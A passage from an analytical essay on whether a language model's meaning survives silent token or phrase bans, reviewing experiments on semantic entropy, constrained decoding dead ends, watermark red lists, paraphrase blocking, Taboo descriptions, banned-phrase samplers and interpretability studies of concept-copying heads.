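1. They ask a model the same question ten times, letting it draw its tokens at random.
2. Another model, GPT-3.5, judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one group.
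3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. They compute the entropy of the totals, $-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$. This is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

Their illustration is also about Paris, with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" in one group. In the invented ant example, the entropy is 1.53 over the seven strings but 0.79 over the four contents. The ban raises the entropy over contents to 1.15.

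Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings scored 0.691, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Grouping answers by content therefore provides information about a model's reliability that the strings alone do not. This doesn't show that the model itself groups them, since a second model does that by reading the output. The groups also depend on how strict the second model is. In one case it separated answers that gave an exact date from answers that gave only the year, much as a strict judge might separate "saucepan" from "pot".

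*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, treating incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. Even if that is right, a model whose answers agree may not have a belief, let alone something it means to say, because the agreement could also come from a phrase that was very common in training.

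Semantic entropy is useful to the redistribution explanation mainly because it helps predict when a ban will produce a workaround. If a model's unrestricted answers share one meaning but vary in wording, banning one wording should usually produce a workaround. If the answers already differ in meaning, or all use the banned word, the ban should often fail to produce one.

### Dead ends

The calculations for the ant assume that a ban removes whole answers and redistributes their probability among the rest, which is called conditioning on the allowed answers. One way to do this is rejection sampling, in which the software generates complete answers and discards any that break the rule. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this method as common but inefficient. A token ban instead masks tokens at one position at a time, without changing the words already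 generated.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, show the difference between conditioning and masking with a model that writes two letters, each A or B. All four strings have a probability of 25%, and the rule forbids AA. Conditioning gives AB, BA and BB a third each. With masking, the model still begins with A half the time, and then it has to write B. All of AA's probability therefore goes to AB, the only other string that begins with A. AB rises to 50%, while BA and BB stay at 25%. AB would still get 50% if the model had given B only a 1 in 10,000 chance of following A.

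Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, produced a similar dead end in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open instruct model, for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and it did this about 90% of the time. When they used masking to restrict it to five-digit strings that either began with 1 or were exactly 00000, only 30% of its strings ended in 1. The mask allowed 0 as the first digit, and the model chose it about half the time, but it could then only produce 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model in which 0 and 1 are equally likely at each digit. Since 00000 is one of 17 allowed strings, it should appear once in 17 attempts on average, but masking produces it half the time.

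The correct probability for a next token $x$ after the text so far, $t$, includes a second factor:

$$q(x \mid t) \propto p(x \mid t) \times a(t, x)$$

Here $a(t, x)$ is the probability that the model, if it continued freely from that token, would finish without breaking the rule. Masking replaces this factor with 1 whenever any allowed ending exists, however unlikely. Calculating $a(t, x)$ exactly would require the probability of every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) still describes this as generally impractical.

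A word ban can cause the same problem. "The capital of France is" is a likely opening largely because " Paris" is likely to follow. A ban on " Paris" takes effect only after the model has written those five words, when no good ending may be left. Conditioning would have made the opening less likely. The list maintainer's advice in the last section, to ban part of a cliché earlier in the sentence, is a manual way of doing this. A phrase ban helps only a little, because it goes back only to the start of the banned phrase and doesn't change the words before it.

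A single extra space can make a likely continuation very improbable. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell from 98% to 5 in 10 million, and the model continued with "ills of the world are seen". A separate space token had rarely appeared there in GPT-2's training data. A ban on tokens with leading spaces could cause the same problem.

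A test by Melcer and colleagues also shows how much the type of workaround can depend on the sampling software. They gave a small instruct model, Mistral 7B, five tasks, such as explaining how to tie a tie. Each time, they told it to avoid a particular vowel and enforced the rule in different ways. Plain masking blocked the letter and left the earlier text unchanged. Their own method went back a variable distance when it reached a forbidden letter, most often to a recent point where the model had several good options.

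When masking removed the letter "i" from instructions about a tie, the tie became a "necktube" and its length was in "unches". The other method produced instructions for "an elegant neckwear look". In a history of AI without the letter "a", masking produced misspellings and Cyrillic letters. Human raters gave the masked texts an average of 3.56 out of 5 for quality, against 4.52 for the other method. They also rated how well each text kept to the spirit of the rule by choosing suitable words, and the masked texts scored 2.32 out of 3, against 2.84.

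The samples are small, with 25 texts per method and one rater per text, and the prompt stated the rule, so the ban wasn't silent. But the model, prompts and forbidden letters stayed the same, and changing how far the software went back turned many misspellings into ordinary rewording. Answers like GPT-4's "twp" may therefore reflect the sampler more than the model. The same may be true of failures, since a person who could never take back a word would also get stuck in sentences with no good ending, however clear her intention.

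### How well the explanation fits

Given the scores before a ban, this explanation predicts whether a workaround or a failure will follow, so it doesn't fit every possible result, even though it covers both. In the "Paris" case it predicts " par" first and " France" second, and both are right, even if the second was partly luck.

Redistributed probability also explains the difference between prose and computer code in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, the 2026 test that blocks a model's top candidates at the start of each word. In prose, the models could often use synonyms or roundabout descriptions instead. In code, they failed when the test blocked a required keyword such as "def", "return" or "for", because few other words can replace it. These failures are only weak evidence against intention, since a programmer would also struggle without "return". She could often replace a "for" loop with a "while"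 loop, but the test blocks whatever the model ranks highest, which may include "while".

Redistribution also puts a limit on what a silent ban can do. Suppose that every answer removed by the ban conveys content $c$, and that these answers had a combined probability of $b$. The content's share then goes from $P(c)$ to

$$P'(c) = \frac{P(c) - b}{1 - b}$$

which is lower than before unless $P(c)$ was already 100%. Masking can't raise the content's share either, because the same inequality applies at each step. A content can survive a silent ban and remain the likeliest, but the ban can't make the model convey it more often. People sometimes do the opposite and become more insistent when someone tries to silence them. A told ban could have that effect on a model.

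For silent bans, the arithmetic always holds, whatever the model outputs. This limits its use as an argument against intention, because it describes how a ban changes the probabilities without explaining what produced them. GPT-3 produced " par" after the ban because that token already had a probability of 13%, but the formula doesn't explain why a fragment of "paris" was seven times as probable as " France".

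The explanation from redistributed probability is compatible with intention. Suppose a chess player has ranked three moves and an official forbids her first choice, so she plays the second. We can predict this from her list without mentioning her plans, but the list is in that order because of her plans. Similarly, if a model had intentions and they shaped its scores, banning a token would redistribute probability in exactly the same way.

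This explanation does undermine the special weight people give to workarounds. We learn nothing from the player's second move that we couldn't have learned from her list. Likewise, the first token of a workaround adds no information to the scores the model computed before the ban took effect. If those scores are evidence of an intention, they were evidence before the workaround appeared. The argument in the first section relies on treating the content's return as a response to an obstacle, but at that step the model hasn't responded to anything.

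The tokens after the substitute's first are more informative, because the model scores them with the start of the substitute already in the text. To write " paris", GPT-3 had to follow " par" with "is", and a model that has begun with "three" still has to produce "pairs".

### Observations that would separate the two

The redistribution explanation is an alternative to intention only if it adds a claim about where the probabilities come from. The natural claim is that they reflect learned associations between words and the contexts they appear in, and that no state of the model represents the content itself. This claim, which we can call the association account, contradicts premise 2, whereas the arithmetic alone is consistent with it.

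A high rate of workarounds wouldn't decide between the two accounts, because both allow it when a model has learned many wordings for one content. Finding more workarounds than conditioning predicts wouldn't help much either. An experimenter could collect unrestricted answers, discard those with the banned word, and use the rest as a baseline, but masking can exceed that baseline even if intention plays no role. In the two-letter example, suppose that AA and AB mean the same thing and the other two strings mean something else. Banning AA lowers the probability of that content from 50% to 33% under conditioning, but masking keeps it at 50%, because the first letter has already determined the meaning.

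A better test would force the model to start with an awkward opening that doesn't determine the content, then check whether it recovers and expresses that content anyway. For the ant, the opening might be "Counting in pairs, you would get to". If the model relies only on associations, it should recover well after openings that resemble the training text and poorly after unusual ones. If it represents the number, it should recover about equally well after both, as long as it can still make sense of the text. Fluency would need a separate check, since the lone space in the proverb shows that an odd token can disrupt a model's output regardless of what the model represents.

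Researchers could also intervene inside the model. If one internal state represents the number of legs, changing it from six to eight should change every wording together, so that "half a dozen" becomes "eight" and "three pairs" becomes "four pairs". This should also work for wordings that the researchers didn't use to find the state. If the wordings instead depend on separate associations, the intervention would change only some of them.

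Evidence of internal planning would also support the claim that the content was there all along and survived the ban, if it showed that a model represented the content several words in advance and chose those words to lead up to it. The claim would be hard to argue if the content could be found only when the substitute was the next word.

Finally, an experimenter could ban the same word with and without telling the model. The formula gives the probabilities expected when the model isn't told. Any further change when it is told must come from its response to the instruction. If the model adjusts its sentences from their first word so that the content still fits, redistribution alone can't explain the adjustment, although the goal may still have come from the prompt.

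## Experiments on how much meaning survives a ban

To test premise 1 directly, researchers would silently ban a fixed word and check whether readers can recover its content from the output. None of the main experiments on bans does this. Researchers have instead measured correct answers to arithmetic problems, correct guesses in a party game, preferences between paraphrases, and marks for prose style. These measures give some indication of whether content survives, but other factors can also affect them.

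### Arithmetic without the preferred words

*Decoding-Level Taboo* provides the largest set of figures on silent bans. Its main task is GSM8K, a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems. A model solves every problem twice, writing out its reasoning before the answer. In the ordinary run, the software always takes the top-scoring token. In the masked run, whenever the top token would start a new word, the software masks it and takes the next best one. The model can then finish the new word freely. In harsher versions, the software masks the top two, four or eight candidates.

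This masking is stricter than an operator's ban because it removes the model's first choice for almost every word. It is also looser, because it removes that choice only at that position, so the same word can appear soon after if another word ranks above it. The main result is retention, the percentage of problems solved in the ordinary run that the model also solves in the masked run. In the table, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

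| Model | Base, 1 token masked | Instruct, 1 token masked | Instruct, 8 tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

With eight tokens masked, all four base models fell below 8%. In three of the four families, the instruct model kept far more of its correct answers than the base model. The gap also appeared when the software sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

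Perhaps the mask simply costs instruct models less. *Decoding-Level Taboo* checks this by measuring the cost of each replacement in bits:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{top token})}{p(\text{replacement})}$$

In the three-token recipe, where " pot" had 84% and " saucepan" had 11%, the swap lowers the log probability by about 2.9 bits. The drop per replacement was larger in the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo instruct models than in their base versions, probably because the instruct models put more of their probability on their first choice. The instruct models kept more answers than the base versions even though, by this measure, the ban was heavier for them.

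The experiment is similar to the awkward-opening test proposed in the last section, because the model has to continue from words it would not otherwise have used. The Gemma instruct model reached the same answer nine times out of ten, even though the software blocked its first choice at nearly every word. This is better evidence for premise 2 than a single substituted word would be. However, the forced words were the model's second choices, so most of them probably fitted the sentence well. A model that relied only on learned associations could recover from those too.

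Larger models generally kept more of the meaning. With one token masked, retention among the Qwen2.5 base models rose from 6% at 0.5 billion weights to 23% at 3 billion, fell to 8% at 7 billion, then rose to 59% at 32 billion and fell to 39% at 72 billion. The instruct versions kept 6% at the smallest size, 93% at 32 billion and 85% at 72 billion. With eight tokens masked, the 32-billion instruct model still kept 74%, compared with 13% for its base version.

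Size also changed the result for Llama. At 70 billion weights, the instruct model's accuracy under the mask was 75% of its ordinary accuracy, and the base model's was 36%. (This ratio differs slightly from retention because it also counts problems that a model solved only under the mask.) Most of the runs across sizes used 100 problems, so small differences mean little. Many of these runs also used compressed models. In one check, with two tokens masked, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 44% compressed and 62% uncompressed.

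The smaller Llama's failures look more like a breakdown in writing than a loss of meaning. On 64 problems, its instruct version answered correctly in the ordinary run but failed with one token masked, usually because it never settled on an answer. One problem required the average of 30 and 20 minutes, and the model kept writing that 60/2 is 30 and 30/2 is 15 until it reached the length limit. On another, it split 216 into longer and longer sums. Doubling the limit did not help. These failures count against retention, but they don't show that the model had lost the meaning of any particular word.

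A correct answer is also only a proxy for preserved content. The problem stays in the prompt, so a model can lose the content of a masked word and still work out the answer again from the question. The marker that identifies the start of a word can miss numerals, so part of the calculation may not have been masked. The scoring also ignores what replaced each masked word. If the top candidate was "total", the score doesn't distinguish between writing "Total", writing "sum" and beginning a different sentence. The experiment measures whether a whole line of reasoning reaches the same answer in other words, whereas premise 1 is about the content of a banned word.

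### Where only one word will do

The same mask almost completely stops models from writing working code, for the reasons given in the last section. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises graded by running the code, every model scored zero at every setting, except that the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B still solved 1 of the 102 exercises it had solved without the mask.

The collapse on multiple-choice questions was more misleading. Each answer in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is a single letter, so masking the top candidate blocks the letter the model was about to give. Scores fell towards the level of guessing at every model size, including 72 billion weights. The scores may understate the model's knowledge, because the format allows only one way to give each answer.

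Retention was highest on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and base and instruct models differed little on it. The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B retained 53% and 45% with one token masked. *Decoding-Level Taboo* attributes the high retention to the many ways to phrase an answer in ordinary language. But trivia answers are often names, which have few synonyms. The mask can also miss the first token of an output and words attached to punctuation, so some of these answers may never have been masked.

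The effect of a ban also depends on where in a word it falls. In a separate test with 100 GSM8K questions, the software masked the top two candidates only in the middle of words. Accuracy dropped to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. The Gemma instruct model scored 1%, compared with 81% under a more severe mask at the start of words. Once a model has written the first half of "saucepan", almost nothing but the second half can follow, whereas before the word began it could have written "pan".

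A ban that ignores meaning makes it possible to estimate how much the number of alternatives matters. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark a model's text so that software can later recognise it as machine-written. The simplest version, called the hard red list, uses such a ban.

1. The previous token sets the starting point of a random number generator.
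2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size.
3. The software masks every red token and draws from the green ones.

A detector can repeat the split and count red tokens. People who don't know the lists use red tokens about half the time, so the chance that one of them writes $T$ tokens with no red ones is $1/2^T$.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a red list that covers half of it bans 25,000 at every step. If $k$ of the possible next tokens would each convey the right content, the chance that the red list contains all of them is about $1/2^k$, which is 50% for one token and 3% for five. If a sentence has three places where only one token will do, the chance that none of those three tokens is banned is 1 in 8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that "Obama" almost always follows "Barack" in many collections of text. When "Obama" is on the red list,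 the model can't finish the name in the usual way.

They therefore recommend a softer version, which adds a constant to the logits of green tokens. In many of their tests the constant was 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. Where many tokens are about equally likely, this cuts the red share from 50% to 12%. But a red token that starts with a 99% probability still has about 96% afterward. The constant therefore changes the wording mainly where the model has several likely options.

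Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small base model, continue about 500 news texts for roughly 200 tokens each. They measured how often the detector worked (98.4% of the time at one setting) and how improbable the text was according to a larger model, but not whether meaning survived. Their sample outputs show why that would be hard to measure in this task. After the opening of an article about the Bee Gees, the unmarked continuation describes the band touring, and the marked one discusses a 1990 album. The prompt left the content open, so random sampling could have changed it without any watermark. After a sports report that the model had apparently memorised, the two continuations match word for word.

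### Rewording a sentence

An experimenter can remove this difficulty by supplying the content. In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) used a ban to make models that tend to copy their input paraphrase it instead. In their method, Dynamic Blocking, whenever the model writes a token from the source sentence, the software bans the token that followed it in the source, but only for the next step.

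If the source is "I like apples and oranges", the ban blocks "apples" after "like", and the model might write "oranges". After "and", the ban blocks "oranges", but "apples" is available again, so the result can be "I like oranges and apples". A permanent ban on the source's words would have ruled this out. The software applies each ban with 50% probability, so that one source can yield several paraphrases. It also develops several candidate sentences at once and keeps the best, which helps it avoid the dead ends of plain masking.

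Niu and colleagues scored the results with a formula that rewards similar meaning and different wording:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{4 \times B^{-1} + (1-C)^{-1}}{5}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $B$ is the similarity in meaning between the source and the paraphrase, which a language model estimates, and $C$ is their overlap in wording. An exact copy scores zero. On a set of questions from Quora, blocking raised the final model's score from 78.9 to 83.1 out of 100. On ParaNMT, a set of sentences that software had paraphrased by translating from Czech, blocking raised the score from 74.0 to 78.0. Even without blocking, the final model had an advantage, because it was trained on paraphrases that an earlier model had produced with blocking.

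A higher score doesn't always mean that more of the content survived. In an invented example, a paraphrase with $B$ at 0.90 and $C$ at 0.50 scores 78, while one with $B$ at 0.85 and $C$ at 0.20 scores 84, even though the second is further from the source in meaning.

On the ParaNMT sentences, human raters also preferred the new system's paraphrase to a rival system's in 40.5% of comparisons and the rival's in 31.0%, with ties in the rest. They preferred it to the dataset's own paraphrase by 49.5% to 36.0%. But they judged overall quality, not meaning alone, and they compared complete systems, so their preferences don't isolate the effect of blocking.

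In one printed example, "You can seduce enemy soldiers, though" becomes "You can, though, seduce enemy troops", which keeps the meaning. In another, a question about the "best" way to lose fat becomes one about the "easiest" way, which can have a different answer. Niu and colleagues chose these examples to show variety in sentence structure, so such changes in meaning may be more common in the full output.

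They explain why the method should work with a brief version of the redistribution explanation. Even when one token is much more probable than the rest, they argue, the tokens ranked below it still include suitable wordings. They attribute a model's ability to paraphrase to the strong correlation between context and meaning. The results fit that view, but they don't show that a model has anything of its own to say, since the source sentence fixes the content.

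### Descriptions for someone to guess

Human readers can test more directly than a formula whether a text conveys its content. Candussio and colleagues asked eight people to read descriptions from their Italian Taboo experiment and guess the target words. They used 80 of the 194 cards and showed each card under two conditions to two different people.

In one condition, the told ban, the model was instructed not to use the forbidden words. Two others enforced the ban during generation, by blocking either individual tokens (the token ban) or whole phrases (the phrase ban). The token ban could be very broad. On the card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, the software blocked 2,171 tokens because the forbidden phrase *per la miseria* contains the Italian words for "for" and "the".

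The fourth condition tried to suppress the concepts behind the forbidden words. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word on the card, Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by that word, and noted which feature the word activated most strongly. As the model wrote each token of its description, they pushed its internal activity away from the average direction of those features.

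People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions under the enforced bans, 31% under feature suppression and 23% under the told ban. The first figure may combine the token ban with the phrase ban, because Candussio and colleagues report only one result for "constrained generation". They don't give the counts, but the unrounded percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. Those counts also give the overall success rate of 30.77%. With samples this small, a gap as wide as that between 38% and 23% would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good.

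The prompts complicate the comparison further. Each one contained an instruction to describe a word in no more than 30 words so that someone could guess it. The goal of conveying the target therefore always came from the prompt. The prompt for the told ban also listed the forbidden words and ruled out words with the same root, but the prompt for feature suppression left out the forbidden words, so the model had no notice of them. Candussio and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used with the enforced bans. The 38% could therefore be a result for bans the model wasn't told about or for bans that the prompt stated and the software also enforced.

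No prompt prohibited using the target word itself in a description. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning, used it in 12.9% of its descriptions with no ban, 3.1% under the told ban, and 17.5% under each of the enforced bans. The rate under the enforced bans is closer to the rate with no ban, so the model's behavior there looks more like that of a model that had not seen the forbidden list. This is only a hint, because a model might also fall back on the target word when it has lost its usual clues.

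These leaks probably also inflated the human scores, because people can easily guess a word that appears in its own description. On average across the models, about 10% of descriptions leaked the target under the enforced bans, compared with 2% under the told ban. If people saw leaked descriptions at those rates and guessed all of them, removing those descriptions would narrow the gap between the methods from 15 points to about 10.

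Feature suppression often failed to keep the forbidden words out. Almost a third of its descriptions used one, and others used related forms. Candussio and colleagues suggest that this method preserves the associations a model needs for an informative description, but a description of a carpenter is also easier to guess if it contains the forbidden clues. Suppression also disrupted the writing. In the guessing study, 45% of the descriptions switched from Italian to another language, mostly English, French or Spanish.

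People weren't tested on descriptions written without a ban, so the human guesses can't show how much content the bans removed. Only two model judges, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, provide that comparison. A judge read each description, and the target counted as found if its first token was among the judge's ten most probable next tokens. The results below are for Gemma's descriptions of all 194 cards.

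| Condition | Kept within the rules | Found by the Gemma judge | Found by the gpt-oss judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Told ban | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Token ban | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Phrase ban | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Feature suppression | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

With the Gemma judge, the enforced bans preserved about 70% of the success rate achieved without a ban, while the ban given as an instruction preserved less than half. The other judge also ranked the instructed ban last. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructions make a model too cautious, so it writes vague descriptions, whereas a mask pushes it towards precise paraphrases. If they are right, telling a model about a ban can remove more content than enforcing it.

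The judges are poor at identifying the target, though. Gemma found it in only 25% of the descriptions that people had written with time to think, while other people guessed 85% of those. When the describers spoke spontaneously and could keep adding clues, people guessed 95%. Both human guessing rates are far higher than the rates for the models' descriptions, even though the human describers also had to avoid forbidden words.

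Some of the models' failures probably have little to do with the ban. Under an enforced ban, Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. Under feature suppression, it described it as a hard bump on the skin. Gemma is a small model and may not have learned the Italian word well.

Taboo also tests only whether a player conveys the target word. If a card for "carpenter" forbids "wood", a player can succeed by mentioning saws and chisels without conveying the idea of wood. A correct guess therefore shows that the player conveyed the target despite the ban, but not that the banned word's meaning came back in another form.

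### Long lists of banned phrases

Operators often ban phrases to improve a model's style. Paech and colleagues tested their Antislop sampler for this purpose on Gemma 3 12B, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns. The model wrote 1,000 pieces of fiction for each setting, and GPT-5 scored them out of 100. The average score was 67.8 without a ban. The sampler removed every listed pattern, and the average score rose slightly.

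Plain token bans with a bias of −100 did much worse. With the 8,000-pattern list, the mark fell to 28, and the output contained heavy repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Such a list blocks so many common fragments that the model can't spell ordinary words. A similar collapse occurred when *Decoding-Level Taboo* masked tokens in the middle of words. The sampler avoids this problem, but it reduced the output rate by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

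The marking scheme covers spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. It doesn't measure whether a story keeps the meaning it would have had without the ban. The name "Elara" is one of the most overused words in Gemma's fiction, appearing about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Paech and colleagues illustrate the replacements with a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", which the model could continue with "Nadia" or "Freya" instead. The story is no worse, but the replacement gives the princess a different name rather than expressing "Elara" in another way.

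Under other bans, the meaning may or may not survive. If the sampler blocks "voice barely above a whisper", the character might murmur, which preserves the content, or she might speak normally. Both versions could get the top style score. A style score can therefore rule out the gibberish and loops that a crude ban can cause, but it can't distinguish workarounds from changes in content.

Limited evidence suggests that banned material returns. The software that Paech and colleagues use to build their ban lists can run extra rounds to catch phrases that become overused only after the first bans take effect. They also cite Jon and colleagues (2023), who tested word bans in machine translation and found that models got around them with small spelling changes and closely related word forms. One would expect content to persist in translation, since a translator has to be faithful to a source text.

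Paech and colleagues tested a weaker ban by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. With the strength set to 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrase, although it still removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories. As with the softer watermark, the penalty had the most effect where the model had other good options.

Paech and colleagues test only creative writing and leave toxic text to future work. Toxic text would be a harder test of whether meaning survives a ban, because an operator who bans slurs presumably wants to stop the hostility as well as the words. A model could express the same contempt politely without scoring lower on style.

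### Conditions that favour survival

Content survives most reliably when the prompt supplies it. The model had the arithmetic problems, the sentences to paraphrase and the articles in Schmalbach's editing test in its prompt while it wrote. TriviaQA is the main exception, because its answers have to come from what the model learned in training. The TriviaQA results suggest that such content can survive too, but this evidence is weaker because the mask may have failed to block some answers.

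Preserving meaning under a ban also takes more words. With one token masked, answers to the arithmetic problems grew to about 1.4 times their usual length. With eight masked, the instruct models from the Gemma and OLMo families wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as much. The Taboo prompt's 30-word limit leaves little room for this, which may be one reason so many descriptions failed. An operator who bans words and also demands short answers will probably lose more content.

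How much meaning survives also depends on how the words are banned, as it did in the vowel test by Melcer and colleagues. A low survival rate under a crude token ban is therefore poor evidence that the model had no stable content to express.

Larger models and instruction-trained models do better under a ban, at least on arithmetic. *Decoding-Level Taboo* tested only open models with at most 72 billion weights, and today's strongest models are probably better at continuing from an awkward word. This is hard to check because many of the services that sell them don't accept token bans. An ordinary explanation for the benefit of instruction training is that it rewards a model for completing the task in the prompt. A base model is trained only to predict what comes next, so drifting into another text after a forced word isn't a failure at what it was trained to do.

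Premise 1 is therefore plausible for large instruct models when they write prose, have room to rephrase and work on a task that the prompt defines. It fails for code, for most small base models and for bans that break up words. The most important case for the argument is a silent ban on a word whose meaning no prompt asked the model to convey, and there is still no good estimate of how often the content returns in that case.

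## Whether models represent meaning apart from words

Premise 2 is that a banned word's content returns because the model represents that content apart from its wording. Output alone can't settle this, because two phrases can mean the same thing to a reader regardless of what produced them. The claim that a model has "meaning above the level of tokens" can mean three different things, which I will name separately because people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

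Equivalence for readers is the weakest of the three. It requires only that wordings such as "6" and "half a dozen" have the same content for anyone who knows English. A shared state also requires that several wordings depend on the same thing inside the model, so that changing it would change them together. Advance content is the most demanding, because the model must hold the content before it writes the words that express it, and the words in between must lead up to it.

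A model could have shared states without advance content if, for example, its state for the number six formed only when the next word was a number. It could also hold something in advance that isn't content, such as a sound. Workarounds alone show only that the different wordings are equivalent for readers. Premise 2 requires a shared state, and the conclusion that an intention survives the ban also requires advance content.

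To look for either, researchers have to record what happens inside the model. At each token position a language model carries a long list of numbers, or vector, which a stack of layers updates one after another. These vectors are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector $h$ with a fixed vector $u_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the logit of token $i$ is the dot product

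$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. This suggests one reason why a synonym so often comes next in line after a banned word. If " pot" and " saucepan" have similar vectors, a state that gives one a high logit will tend to give the other a high logit too. A token ban changes $z_i$ and doesn't touch $h$.

### Rules that familiar text works against

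A model's output can still be evidence against the association account if that account makes the output unlikely enough. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to produce such output with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They described each language's rules in ordinary prose and gave no examples. The rules combine features that are rare or unknown in human languages, so the word patterns a model has learned often lead to the wrong answer.

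They challenge the view that a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to follow or accompany others. They call this the strong "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, after a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each.

The initial results cover three families of rules. The first separates mentioning something in the prompt from instructing the model to use it. The second requires the model to treat a similarity in meaning as irrelevant. The third requires translations that keep the relations between the parts of a text while changing its surface almost completely. In all three, outputs moved in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama base model's outputs moved less than those of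 the other models.

This is a problem for a crude version of the association account, since no training text contains these languages. It is weaker evidence for a shared state. Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof and don't identify the abstractions involved. They also concede that almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. The prompt also supplied both the rule and the goal, as it does when the model is told about a ban.

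### Copying by token and by meaning

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched four open models for the parts that copy text. They focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Earlier researchers had found heads that copy one token at a time. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which a tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, such a head finds the earlier "w" and raises the probability of "ax".

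Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy the whole word, and searched for them as follows.

1. They wrote a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then began the string a second time.
2. They made a corrupted version in which the first half contained other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output from the original text, at the last position before the word's second appearance, and inserted it into the corrupted text.
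4. They checked whether the probability of "ax" rose one token later.

At the position where the researchers made the change, the next token is "w", followed by "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely from there is probably carrying information about more than the next token. Few of the heads that did this best were also among the best at copying tokens. Their effect on "ax" and its equivalents was also at least three times as large as any head's effect on an arbitrary token two places ahead.

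Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads by replacing its outputs with average values. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. It copied ordinary English words well in both cases, presumably because either group can do this without the other.

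When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it paraphrased the sentence instead. "Comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and a phrase about opalescent light moved to the end. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

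The model paraphrased because the researchers had disabled attention heads that reproduce exact tokens. No words were banned, and the original wording was available at every step, so the paraphrase can't be explained by probability shifting from banned tokens to others. It did leave out the narrator's remark that he had reread his comments "not without pleasure". The examples are also hand-picked, and Feucht and colleagues chose to disable 32 heads because disabling too many stops the copying altogether.

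A further experiment is stronger evidence for a shared state. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish for "child" into Italian. They inserted those outputs into a second prompt, which asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese for "child". When they instead transferred the outputs of another group of heads, which carry information about the task, the model translated the second prompt's own word, but into the first prompt's target language.

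This comes close to meeting premise 2, at least for words. The same internal signals determine the content across languages, and changing them changes the content. The results are less clear for Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on far less text, and the two routes are harder to separate when each word is a single token. Another limitation is that the content was already in the prompt. Still, the two routes may help explain why Schmalbach's penalised edits preserved so many facts. The penalty interfered with copying particular tokens, but a concept route could have kept supplying the source article's content.

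### Internal states with words attached

When a model translates or copies text, the content is visible in both the prompt and the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines content that appears in neither. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an internal state into a ranked list of tokens. For each layer $\ell$ they estimate how a small change to the state there would change the final state, at the same position and at later ones:

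$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

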